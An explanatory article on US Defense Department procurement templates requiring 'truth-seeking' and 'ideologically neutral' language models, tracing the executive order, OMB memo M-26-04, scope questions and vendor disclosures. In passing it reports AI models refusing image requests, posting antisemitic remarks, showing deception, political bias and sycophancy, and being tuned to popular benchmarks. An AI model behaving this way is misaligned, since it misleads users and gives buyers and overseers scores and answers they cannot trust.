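# The Pentagon's October 2026 contract templates for "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral" AI

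## What the October 2026 memo says and the rules behind it

On October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, who heads contracting policy at the US Department of Defense, sent the department's acquisition leaders a memo about buying large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that answers prompts in ordinary language. The Trump administration wants the LLMs that federal agencies buy to meet two requirements, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, which it calls the Unbiased AI Principles. The memo gives military buyers text for writing those requirements into contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), published by the trade news site DefenseScoop on October 23, lists the recipients as acquisition leaders in the Army, Navy and Air Force, in the Special Operations, Cyber and Transportation Commands, and in the Pentagon's agencies and field activities.

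The memo has three attachments, each for a different stage of a purchase. The first is a memorandum that the requiring activity, the military office that needs the product, uses to choose how much vendors must disclose about their model. The second is standard language for the solicitation, the government's invitation for offers, telling vendors which documents to submit as proof that they comply. The third is contract language that buyers can put into the Statement of Work or Performance Work Statement, which sets out what the contractor must deliver or achieve. Harper describes these templates without reproducing them. He adds that the memo recommends defining key terms, telling vendors clearly what to submit, and making the documents a formal part of the proposal, so an offer without them would presumably be incomplete.

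Tenaglia wrote that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. He also called the guidance "flexible" and said that components of the "DoW" (Department of War, the administration's preferred name for the Defense Department) could tailor the wording "to fit the specific context and risk level" of each purchase. These statements are consistent if contracts must include such terms but buyers may choose how to phrase them. How far buyers may trim the wording and still comply depends on the White House documents that Tenaglia was carrying out.

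### What prompted the order

In February 2024 Google released an image generator for its Gemini chatbot that drew American founding fathers as Black and Asian men and Vikings as ethnically diverse. Google executives apologized. The company said Gemini had overcorrected for diversity, even in "cases that should clearly not show a range" (NPR on Michigan Public, 2025).

Several of Donald Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley thought the pictures were deliberate. "It's 100% intentional," the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast, according to an Associated Press story that WCCB Charlotte ran as *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants*. He claimed that squads of people at such companies write these policies down and encode them into the systems. The Star's copy of the same story (2025) traces the idea of an order to more than a year of podcasts and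 social media posts by investors including David Sacks, who became Trump's top AI adviser.

Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) that Sacks designed the order with Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser. Sacks turned to the conservative strategist Chris Rufo for a definition of "woke". Asked about the order's target, Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) put the same idea more broadly, recommending that the government contract only with frontier LLM developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias."

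Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. The order cites three incidents without naming the models. In one, a model changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings in pictures. In another, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while making them for other races. In the third, a model said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two incidents involve pictures, but the order's purchasing rule applies to models that generate "natural-language responses".

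All three also point in the same political direction. Days before xAI announced a defense contract worth up to $200 million that July, its chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic remarks praising Hitler, according to the AP story carried by The Star. The order does not mention that episode. A White House fact sheet from the same day as the order, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), lists it alongside measures against DEI in federal contracting, the Foreign Service and the Defense Department. Sacks's remark seems to describe fairly what the drafters had in mind, however a neutral reader might interpret the principles on their own.

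The order is based on the government's role as a customer. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how AI models work when they are sold to private customers, but that it must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas. A developer that doesn't sell to federal agencies, directly or through others, therefore has no duties under the order.

### The two principles

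Under the truth-seeking requirement, LLMs "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and they must acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory." If a staff officer asks how many soldiers died in a battle for which the surviving records disagree, an LLM that confidently gives a single figure would fail to acknowledge uncertainty, even if the figure later turned out to be right. No LLM answers every factual question correctly, so the strictest reading of "shall be truthful" would prevent the government from buying any of them. But Trump directed the White House budget office to "account for technical limitations" when it explained the order to agencies, which suggests a standard short of perfection.

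The neutrality principle has two sentences. Under the first, an LLM must be neutral and nonpartisan, and it must not "manipulate responses" to promote "ideological dogmas such as DEI." The second forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in what a model writes, except for judgments that the user asked for or can easily find out about.

That exception covers two cases. If a user asks for the best conservative case against a bill, the model can write it, because the user prompted the slant. If a developer has given the model a standing instruction with a political tilt, the developer can comply by disclosing it to users. The order directs the budget office to let vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), specifications, evaluations or similar documents.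 For developers, this half of the principle is largely a rule against hidden judgments. A model that manipulates its answers may still violate the principle despite disclosure, because the sentence about the model has no such exception.

Intent is harder to judge, and the order gives buyers no rule for deciding unclear cases. A model may lean one way because of the text it learned from, without anyone intending it. The sentence about developers would not cover that case. The sentence about the model might, depending on whether a tool can "manipulate" a response by accident. Even Gemini's pictures of the founding fathers are hard to classify. If Andreessen was right, Google encoded a judgment on purpose. By Google's account, it wanted its pictures to show a range of people, but not in eighteenth-century scenes, so a deliberate instruction had an unintended result.

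The order is also unclear about whether a buyer should examine the developer's methods or the product. It allows agency heads to procure only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the principles, which suggests examining the methods. But it requires them to write contract terms under which the LLM itself must "comply with" the principles, which suggests examining the product.

On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies spend and manage, issued its instructions as memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), restates both of the order's principles nearly verbatim but drops "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas". Axios, in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, noted that the word "woke" appears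 only where Vought cites the order's title, and judged that the guidance reads more like the government's treatment of high-risk contracts.

Taken alone, OMB's restatement applies equally to dogmas of the left and the right. But an OMB memo cannot amend the order, so an official who wanted to treat DEI as the leading case could still cite Trump's text, including an introductory passage that counts the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory" and "systemic racism" as DEI. Harper quotes the principles from the order, including the mention of DEI, and does not say which version the Pentagon's templates use. The difference could matter a good deal to a vendor, since only the order's version mentions a specific body of ideas.

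### From the White House to the Pentagon

Trump gave OMB 120 days to issue guidance, and OMB took 141. His order required the guidance to avoid being too prescriptive, give vendors latitude in how they comply, and make exceptions where appropriate for national security systems, which are government systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work.

Under M-26-04, agencies must include contractual requirements on the principles in any LLM solicitation or order they issue after December 11, 2025. They should add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend the contract. Vought also gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, which had to include a way for agency staff to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies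 to apply it to them where practicable. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), described the requirements mainly as disclosure duties for contractors. That seems right, since Vought didn't forbid any particular model or set a passing score.

At least one passage of the Pentagon's templates comes almost directly from M-26-04. Harper quotes a sentence from an attachment explaining that the information a buyer can get depends on the contractor's place in the software supply chain. Vought's memo has the same sentence with "vendor" instead of "contractor". This suggests that Tenaglia's office worked from OMB's text, though one sentence is thin evidence about the rest of the templates.

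The Pentagon appears to have missed the March deadline by more than seven months. It seems to have published no policy for carrying out M-26-04 before Tenaglia's memo, and Harper mentions none, though internal instructions may exist. The closest it came was the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity", but he cited neither M-26-04 nor Executive Order 14319. The contract language he ordered instead concerned the military's freedom to put AI to "any lawful use".

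Other departments were also late, though by less. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff dated May 8, made the requirements mandatory across that department about two months after the deadline.

OMB's rule for new solicitations took effect in December 2025 whether or not an agency had its own policy, and it bound the Army, Navy and Air Force directly because Vought's definition of "agency" includes the military departments. For the next ten months, a Pentagon buyer with an LLM purchase inside the rule's scope had to include terms on the two principles, apparently without department-wide text to copy. The templates may not stay in their present form for long. M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, less than fourteen months after Tenaglia signed, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, so agency heads would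 still have to put terms on the principles into their LLM contracts, but OMB's detailed instructions for doing so would lapse.

### How a template differs from a clause

Federal buyers follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for purchases across the government, and Pentagon buyers also follow a defense supplement, the DFARS. Changing either normally means publishing a proposed rule and taking public comment. An agency can move faster by using a class deviation, an approved departure from the regulations for a class of contracts. In December 2025 Tenaglia's office announced 31 of them, effective February 1, 2026. According to HKA's *U.S. Department of War Memo*, the office could issue them on its own, with proposed rules for public comment to follow during 2026.

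Contracting staff must follow a class deviation. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), which Tenaglia signed in July 2026, "contracting officers must use" revised rules on security and supply chains in place of the published ones. The attached rules include numbered provisions on Chinese telecommunications equipment, which contracting officers must insert without changing the wording in all solicitations, even those for ordinary commercial products.

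Harper reports nothing to suggest that the October memo is a class deviation or that its contract language has a DFARS clause number. A contracting officer who rewrites the template to suit a low-risk purchase is doing what Tenaglia invited. An officer who leaves out the principles altogether breaches M-26-04 and the order, but does not omit a clause that the DFARS prescribes. Vendors will probably see terms vary between contracts. A company that sells the same model to the Army and to Cyber Command could face two definitions of neutrality and two lists of documents, both legitimate under the memo.

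Fixed clauses also have drawbacks. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, has drafted one on protecting government data in LLM systems. Under the draft, the contracting officer "must insert the clause" whenever an LLM will process government data. CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), from a trade association of government contractors, objected that "processed by" is ambiguous and could cover far too much. If a mandatory clause has a badly worded trigger, the problem affects every contract that the trigger covers. A template leaves more to the judgment of the contracting officer, who may know the purchase well but very little about language models.

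Tenaglia's choice of form also fits the wider policy of his office, which covers more than $470 billion in contract obligations a year. In a February 2026 interview with Benjamin Tyree (2026) of *Defense Acquisition* magazine, he described cutting requirements that no statute compels so that "we can offer more discretion for our workforce". Under a separate Trump order, the FAR should contain only provisions that a statute requires or that are "essential to sound procurement". The Unbiased AI Principles come from an executive order, not a statute, so a new mandatory clause would have fit poorly with that policy. This is an inference from the timing and the policy. Harper reports no explanation from Tenaglia except that he wanted flexibility.

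### Who does what in a purchase

In a military purchase, an office called the requiring activity states what it needs and judges whether a product would do the job. The contracting officer runs the competition, signs the contract, and is the only one of the two who can change or end it. Under Tenaglia's July class deviation, when the Pentagon dropped certain cybersecurity requirements, program managers and requiring activities had to start the changes to open solicitations, and contracting officers had to issue them. Similarly, under the October attachments, the requiring activity selects the level of disclosure, and the contracting officer issues the documents containing the solicitation and contract language.

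In a hypothetical purchase, a military command wants an AI assistant to summarize reports, draft briefing papers and answer questions for its headquarters staff. The headquarters directorate that asked for the tool is the requiring activity. It has $4 million to spend and expects to buy through a reseller, a company that sells access to other firms' software. A large AI developer supplies the assistant's model and has a contract with the reseller but not with the command.

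The directorate starts with the selection memorandum and decides what it needs to know about the model. The contracting officer adds solicitation language adapted to those choices and invites offers. The winning reseller signs a contract whose work statement contains the terms on truth-seeking and neutrality. The reseller must then supply the command with a model that complies, although the reseller did not train the model and may never have seen its system prompt.

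Vought anticipated this arrangement, which he called common in federal purchasing. He wrote that when an agency buys through a third party, both the information available and the chance of changing the product depend on "the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate". He told agencies to consider such "nuances" when deciding how to apply the requirements. He did not say what a contracting officer should do if the developer refuses to help, and in this purchase the command has no contract with the developer that could force it to.

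## Deciding whether a purchase is covered

Whether a purchase is covered depends on whether the product contains an LLM, how the Pentagon acquires it, what kind of system it will run in, and the date and legal form of the agreement. Harper mentions no scope test in the October memo, so for now a buyer has to take these criteria from the White House documents. Buying through a reseller, as the command in the example does, does not exempt a purchase, nor does a low price, since the order and M-26-04 set no minimum.

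### Is there an LLM in the product?

Trump's order defines an LLM as a generative AI model whose training on "vast, diverse datasets" enables it to "generate natural-language responses to user prompts", and Vought kept that definition. The law firm McCarter & English (2026) lists chatbots, auto-complete writing aids and translation tools as examples. Translation tools are the least clearly covered, because a small model trained only on matched Russian and English sentences has hardly been trained on diverse data, and a sentence submitted for translation may not be a "prompt". Vought applied the rules to any LLM an agency procures, however the agency deploys, modifies or uses it, so a general-purpose chatbot used only to sort email is still covered.

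Many buyers will get LLMs as features of other software. Vought told agencies to request information about a model's development and operation in those cases too, and he set no minimum for how much of the product the model must make up. His example was a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, for which he thought truth-seeking would probably matter more than neutrality. So a buyer can weigh the two principles differently depending on what the tool is for.

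Contract terms are mandatory in a solicitation "for procurement of an LLM", so a vendor could argue that an agency buying maintenance software is not procuring an LLM, even if the software includes one. The passage on embedded models requires agencies only to request information. But Vought counts companies that offer LLMs within broader products as third-party LLM providers, and he tells agencies to make sure that what those companies offer complies. A contracting officer who leaves out the terms because the model is only one feature is taking a risk.

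Image and voice generators are not LLMs unless they also answer in text. For those that are not LLMs, Vought told agencies to use his guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request. If an agency decides that the requirements should apply in full, it must put them in the contract. McCarter & English write that the principles "are to be applied to non-LLM systems", which goes further than the order, in which Trump asked OMB only for factors to help agency heads decide whether to apply them. Agencies can therefore decide whether to apply the principles to an image generator sold on its own. Vought also left the decision to agencies for AI that generates nothing, such as a model that spots vehicles in drone video, but he listed no factors specific to that kind of AI.

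### Is the Pentagon buying the model?

Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to an LLM they acquire under a "free, open-source license". This is practical because an engineer who downloads a model from a public site has no vendor to question and no contract to add terms to. Vought still wants agencies to have procedures for checking such a model against the principles before they use it.

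Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, under licenses that restrict who may use them or for what, and many people would not call those licenses open source. A company may also charge for running a free model on its own servers, a case for which M-26-04 has no rule. It is safer to treat the paid service as a procurement, since the buyer has a vendor who can answer questions and accept terms.

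If the Pentagon builds its own LLM, it must consider whether to apply the requirements. Vought "expected" documentation either way, and it should at least cover how the agency trained and evaluated the model, what controls it built in, and how its developers deal with feedback from users. The line between building and buying is less clear when a contractor trains a custom model for the Pentagon. If the contract calls for delivery of the finished model, it looks like a procurement even if military staff supplied the data and directed the work.

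M-26-04 also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally, for administrative purposes, while doing other work. A construction company whose clerk drafts invoices with a chatbot clearly falls within the exclusion. A consulting firm that uses the same chatbot to write the study the Pentagon is paying for is a harder case. The firm fits Vought's example of incidental use, in which a contractor chooses to use AI when the contract neither directs nor needs it, but writing the main deliverable is hardly administrative. The firm's better argument may be that the Pentagon is buying a study rather than procuring an LLM.

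### Will the model run in a national security system?

For the Pentagon, the exemption that matters most is the one for national security systems, where Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles but did not require it. The definition is in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) for federal information security, at 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6). It covers information systems that agencies use or operate, and those that contractors or other organizations use or operate for them. Such a system qualifies if its function, operation or use:

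- involves intelligence activities;
- involves cryptologic activities related to national security;
- involves command and control of military forces;
- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system; or
- is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions".

A system also qualifies, whatever its function, if procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

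Congress made an exception for routine administrative and business applications, including payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. The exception applies only to the last item in the list, on systems critical to missions. A payroll program is therefore outside the definition if it runs on an unclassified network, but inside it if the network is always under classified protection.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, shows how much use probably remains outside. MeriTalk reported that more than 1.7 million of the department's more than 3 million personnel had signed up between the portal's launch in December 2025 and the end of August 2026. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported an even higher figure in late September. The Department of War's launch announcement described all the portal's tools as certified for "Controlled Unclassified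 Information" at Impact Level 5, a security grade for sensitive material. Military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, which joined Google's Gemini there on August 31, have the same accreditation. Fortune (2026) reported that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, and that much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. These tasks resemble the examples Congress gave when it excluded routine business systems.

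An unclassified system can still be exempt because of what it does. For GenAI.mil, it seems more sensible to consider what the portal is for than what a few of its millions of users do with it. One could say that the portal's use "involves" command and control when an officer drafts an order to a battalion on it, but that reading would exempt the entire portal. The Pentagon's own determination would carry more weight than either argument, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one.

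The Pentagon also runs LLMs on classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the Pentagon's plan to replace one large developer's models on those systems. Purchases for classified systems, including any copy of GenAI.mil on a classified network, would normally be exempt from M-26-04. Most of the Pentagon's LLM use, by number of users, is probably still subject to the memo, but the exempt uses may account for a large part of the harm that false answers could cause.

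It is unknown whether the October memo narrows, keeps or ignores the exemption, which Harper's report does not mention. Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory, and since those directives include the exemption, a buyer could reasonably assume that it still applies. But Tenaglia could also have acted on Vought's encouragement and extended the requirements to classified work. He sent the memo to Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, which buy for operations, though both also buy plenty of ordinary office software.

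A single license may cover both kinds of system, and M-26-04 has no rule for that case. Since the requirements apply to the unclassified part, the contract needs the terms, and the contracting officer can specify which uses they govern. The officer should also ask the requiring activity for a written statement of the system's status, because a contracting specialist is badly placed to judge whether software is critical to a military mission.

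### Is the contract new?

Agencies often sign an umbrella contract and then buy under it for years. M-26-04's mandatory rule for purchases after December 11, 2025 covers orders under these contracts as well as solicitations, so a new order for an LLM needs the terms even if the umbrella contract dates from 2024.

Agencies must add the terms to existing contracts, where practicable, by the next option to extend. The government generally has to exercise an option on the terms both sides have already agreed, so the contracting officer first needs the vendor's signature on a modification. The buyer has the most leverage at this point, because a vendor that wants another year of revenue has a reason to sign. But a vendor that the military cannot easily replace might ask for more money or refuse, and M-26-04 does not settle whether the agency must then let the contract end. The officer could probably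 record the refusal, explain why a change was not practicable, and extend the contract.

The date a product appears does not reliably show which rule applies. ChatGPT and Grok appeared on GenAI.mil more than eight months after M-26-04, but the Pentagon may be paying for them under earlier agreements. If the Pentagon needed a new order to add them, the mandatory rule would apply, provided M-26-04 covers that type of agreement.

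If M-26-04 expires on schedule on December 11, 2027, terms in contracts signed before then would still bind the vendors. For new purchases, the rule for classified systems could become stricter on paper if nothing replaces the memo. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, requires terms in "each Federal contract for an LLM" and doesn't exempt national security systems. Trump instead told OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate". The exemption for those systems comes from M-26-04, as do the exclusions for free open-source models and incidental use. OMB could prevent the lapse by extending the memo, and agency lawyers might argue that the old exemption still showed what was appropriate, but a buyer planning a classified purchase for 2028 can't count on either.

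### Is it a contract at all?

The Pentagon buys much of its frontier AI through other transaction agreements, which Congress allows it to sign outside ordinary procurement rules, mostly for research and prototypes. Its $200 million award to OpenAI in June 2025 was one. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had earlier used an agreement of this type, called Tradewind, to speed up AI buying. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Announces Broad Acquisition Reform Initiatives* listed increased use of such agreements among the likely effects of the Pentagon's later reforms.

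Nothing public shows whether the October templates apply to other transactions. Harper describes language for solicitations, work statements and "final contracts". These are ordinary procurement terms, although negotiators of other transactions use some of them too. The White House texts don't make this clear either. Trump's order covers each federal "contract" for an LLM, but the statute authorizing other transactions describes them as something other than contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. A drafter who wanted to include other transactions could easily have named them.

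On the other side, an other transaction is still a binding exchange of promises for money, which most people would call a contract. Trump also told agency heads to "procure only those LLMs" that meet the principles, without limiting the instruction to purchases under the FAR. His stated aim was to keep biased models out of government, which doesn't depend on the legal form of the deal. The argument from purpose seems slightly stronger for the order, while the argument from wording seems stronger for M-26-04, which refers to solicitations, orders and contract options. A court or an agency lawyer could reasonably reach either conclusion.

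If other transactions are outside the rules, a directorate spending $4 million on an office assistant must include terms that the Pentagon could omit from a $200 million deal with a leading developer. The two sides of an other transaction can still agree to terms on truth-seeking and neutrality. A successful prototype can also lead to a production deal without a new competition, and M-26-04 applies if the Pentagon writes that deal as an ordinary contract.

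### The Energy Department's "predominant function" test

The Department of Energy uses a narrower test for embedded AI. Its May 2026 letter applies when an AI system or service, or the use of LLMs, is "a predominant function" of what the department is buying. Common commercial products with AI as a minor element (the letter's example is Microsoft Office) may be exempt. This exception comes from M-25-21, an earlier OMB memo on agencies' use of AI, and has no equivalent in M-26-04. The department also excluded its management and operating contracts for now, because it had not worked out how to apply the policy to research. Outside organizations run most of its national laboratories under such contracts.

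In other respects the Energy test is broader than OMB's, since it covers all kinds of AI. It is also inconsistent. The instructions for new solicitations refer to any AI system or service that "utilizes LLM", without mentioning predominance, and the attached clause belongs in several types of service contract "involving AI systems". An Energy contracting officer buying help-desk support with a small built-in chatbot could use the letter to justify either including or omitting the clause.

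The predominance test fits badly with Vought's references to "any LLM" and to models integrated into other products. It does have some basis in the order, since a contract for a logistics platform is not naturally a "contract for an LLM". It would also spare the Pentagon, which buys enormous amounts of software, from collecting paperwork on every writing aid, which would bring it little benefit. But Tenaglia invited components to tailor the templates' language to context and risk, not to decide that M-26-04 does not apply. For a minor feature, including a short clause and requesting the basic documents would be safer than leaving the principles out.

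### Four purchases

The command's AI assistant is covered because it is an LLM product bought under a new contract. Buying through a reseller doesn't affect coverage. This example assumes the assistant will run on an unclassified network. Its tasks are routine office work, although for a military headquarters. If the directorate later wants it to help direct forces in the field, the system's status could change, so the file should record why the command bought it. The assistant would also be covered under Energy's test, because the LLM is nearly the whole product.

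A targeting aid on a classified network that reads intelligence reports and suggests which buildings an enemy unit is using is exempt. Either its permanent classified protection or its part in intelligence work would be enough to qualify it for the exemption. The buyer may still adopt the principles voluntarily, and truth-seeking has clear value here, because an officer needs to know when two reports disagree about whether a building is empty. The value of neutrality is less clear. A commenter quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asks what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". Other rules still apply, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons if the system falls within it. Hegseth's January instruction against ideological "tuning", as quoted on the R Street page, makes no exception for classified systems.

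An Air Force depot has used the same parts-tracking software since 2024, and the vendor has since added an LLM that summarizes repair histories. The depot's next option to extend the contract is in March 2027. Logistics software is normally a routine business application, so the national security exemption is unlikely to apply. Under the better reading of M-26-04, the embedded model is covered, and the contracting officer should try to add the terms before using the option. Energy's test would probably exclude the purchase, since the depot is paying to track parts. The neutrality principle has little to do with repair histories, but the truth-seeking principle matters because a summary that invents a repair could ground an aircraft or keep an unsafe one flying.

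Finally, suppose an Army laboratory downloads a model under a free, open-source license and its own engineers train it further on unclassified field manuals. M-26-04 does not require contract terms here, and there is no vendor to sign them. The laboratory should check the original model against the principles before using it. Once the engineers have retrained it, the Army has arguably developed its own model, in which case Vought would expect records of the training and evaluation. If the laboratory instead pays a company to retrain and host the model, it has a vendor and a contract, and it is safer to treat the purchase as covered.

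## Deciding what information to ask vendors for

Once a requiring activity establishes that M-26-04 covers its purchase, it uses the first of the October templates to choose how much vendors must disclose about their models. Harper does not list the template's options. They probably follow M-26-04, in which Vought named four items that agencies must request in every LLM solicitation and a longer list for uses that call for more information.

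M-26-04 requires the buyer to get enough information to determine whether the LLM complies, and an attachment to Tenaglia's memo repeats this. Neither list replaces that basic duty, so an office that has collected all four minimum items and still can't tell must ask for more. Vought didn't say how much is enough, so the requiring activity should write down why it asked for the amount it did.

The Interior Department starts this work earlier in a purchase. Under its procedure, *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which McInerny and Brandon issued in January 2026, program staff first list the foreseeable uses and document the risks. They also decide, with an AI specialist, whether the use is "high impact", which roughly means that the AI's output will be the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Next they check whether the department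 already has a tool they could reuse, and they arrange product demonstrations where these are feasible and worth the cost. After these steps, the contracting officer issues a solicitation, which for an LLM must require vendors to provide enough information to judge compliance with the two principles. The procedure refers staff to Vought's lists for the details.

That sequence would suit Pentagon offices too. An office that has watched a demonstration and read the developer's public documents can ask the vendor only for what it still doesn't know.

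### The four minimum items

An **acceptable use policy** sets out what the developer allows customers to do with the product and what it prohibits. It can hint at both principles. If the policy warns customers not to rely on the model for legal decisions, the developer probably doubts its accuracy there. If it forbids campaign material, or some kinds of speech about particular groups, the buyer learns where the developer has taken a position on a contested issue. But the policy applies to users, not the model, so it shows little about how the model answers questions the policy allows.

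**Model, system and data cards** are the most useful of the four. A model card describes the trained model, a system card describes the larger product with its safeguards, and a data card describes the data. Vought wrote that cards often summarize the training process, the risks the developer found and how it responded to them, and the model's scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. He added that vendors rarely produce all three kinds, and his wording lets them submit just one. A card may report how often the model invents facts, which bears directly on truth-seeking, or the results of a test for political bias. But M-26-04 doesn't specify what a card must contain, so it may include neither. Hickok (2026) warned in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that without a minimum level of detail the request could become a "bureaucratic exercise with generic answers".

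**End-user resources** are tutorials, developer guides and similar materials. Staff can learn from a good guide where the model is weak and how to make it show its sources, which supports truth-seeking. The guide can also matter for neutrality, because it is the one document on the list where a developer would naturally tell users about a political judgment built into the model.

A **feedback mechanism**, which can be as simple as a general inbox, lets users report outputs that violate the principles. A buyer learns nothing about the model from it before purchase, but could ask what the vendor has changed in response to earlier complaints. Hickok objects that the vendor, not the government, usually receives the complaint and decides what to do about it. M-26-04 separately requires agencies to have their own reporting process.

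The minimum list omits the system prompt and covers evaluations only if a card reports them, although Trump's order names both among the documents that vendors can use to disclose ideological judgments. A buyer who asks only for the minimum may never see the material most likely to reveal a built-in political judgment.

The order doesn't say to whom the vendor must disclose the system prompt, and staff who use the tool can't read a copy kept in the contracting officer's file. If a vendor relies on disclosure to justify a slant, the office should ask for a version that its own staff can read.

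### The enhanced list

Vought let an agency ask for more information, "depending on its planned use" of the model, provided the request focuses on actions directly relevant to the principles. His suggestions, grouped under four headings, are examples, so an office can pick single items from them.

On training, an agency can ask what the developer did to make answers factual and ground them in sources. It can also ask for the system prompt, especially any instructions about information that is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. If a staff officer asks about casualties in a battle for which the records disagree, a prompt that tells the model to give the range and explain the disagreement supports truth-seeking, while one that tells it always to give a single direct answer works against it. For neutrality, the system prompt is the closest a buyer will get to direct evidence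 of what the developer intended, because the developer wrote it. A prompt with no slanted instructions is weaker evidence than one that has them, since a developer can also teach a model a slant through its training examples.

The same group covers the kinds of output that the developer's filters block and its use of red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers) to look for bias. It also covers any training done abroad and any changes the developer made to obey foreign regulations. The changes are more useful to ask about, because a developer that altered its model to satisfy a foreign censor may have made it unreliable on that country's history, which would violate both principles. Knowing that some of the training was done abroad shows very little by itself.

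Model evaluations are the vendor's own test results. Vought suggested asking for bias results and the method used, such as whether the vendor compared answers to matching prompts from opposed political sides. He also suggested asking for scores on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones, in several languages if necessary. A model that does well on straightforward questions but gives confident answers to ambiguous ones fails the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty, and a single accuracy score wouldn't show this. Hickok objects that vendors choose these tests and can tune their models to popular benchmarks. That is a good reason to ask for the method, though knowing it won't make the vendor's test independent.

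Enterprise-level controls are product features more than disclosures. They include a place for the agency to add standing instructions, tools for comparing outputs, and features that make the model cite its sources. Citations probably help most with truth-seeking, because a staff officer can check them without understanding AI. An agency could use the standing instructions to make a model flag doubtful claims, but it could also use them to introduce its own slant.

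The last group, third-party modifications, applies when the vendor did not develop the model. The vendor then discloses what it added to change the model's output, such as filters, system prompts or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). These additions can bias a model that was neutral. The Department of Energy's contract clause goes further than Vought by also requiring contractors to explain, on request, how their changes are likely to affect behavior, bias and risk. Hickok points out that M-26-04 does not explicitly ask for the datasets, code and tools that the original developer took from others.

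### What developers already publish

Large developers generally publish usage policies, user guides and contact details for all their customers, so providing three of the four minimum items should take them almost no extra work. Their cards vary much more, as Hickok found when she looked at OpenAI and xAI, whose models the Pentagon now offers on GenAI.mil.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 says the company trained the model on "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, material from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provided. A buyer can't tell from this which specific sources OpenAI used or how much of each, so they can't judge whether the sources were politically lopsided or historically unreliable.

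xAI published no card at all when it first released Grok 4. The card it published later acknowledged deception, political bias and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but Hickok found no meaningful detail on what xAI had done about them. The card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

Any of these cards would apparently satisfy the minimum request, since M-26-04 doesn't specify what a card must contain. But a card might not satisfy the duty to obtain sufficient information. For example, a buyer with only the Grok 4.1 card would have no vendor evidence about political bias and would have to ask for evaluations.

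All three cards describe models from 2025, so an officer buying today needs the card for the exact version on offer. Even that card may not accurately describe what the military would get, because a developer may give a government edition different instructions and filters from the public product. Hickok notes that outsiders can't see what those editions contain. The solicitation should ask the vendor to state in writing how the military version differs from the one in the card.

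### How much to ask for

Vought's only explicit example of a use that may need extra documents is an LLM that faces the public. If a military recruiting office put a chatbot on its website, a false statement about enlistment terms or a partisan remark would reach an applicant before any officer had read it. A tool that drafts press releases also produces text for the public, but it carries less risk because a Pentagon instruction on public affairs requires components to plan for staff to oversee and approve generative AI output, according to ExecutiveGov. The case for requesting the full list of documents is therefore stronger for the chatbot.

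Internal tools can also carry high stakes. Before the Energy Department issues a solicitation, the requiring office assesses whether the purchase is low, moderate or high impact. A high-impact purchase needs written agreement from the department's chief AI officer, a legal review and cybersecurity approval before award. Energy lists the enhanced items in its contract as information the government may demand later. This spares vendors from preparing documents that may go unread, but the department may choose a winner without seeing the information. A Pentagon office that expects the evidence to affect its choice should ask for it in the solicitation.

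What to request also depends on the tool's purpose. For Vought's cybersecurity summarizer, truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality. Its buyer could ask how the developer grounds answers in the incident logs, how often the model invents details, and whether each sentence links to a log entry. Results from a test on abortion or gun control would add almost nothing. But the buyer of an assistant that prepares background papers on foreign elections needs evidence on both principles.

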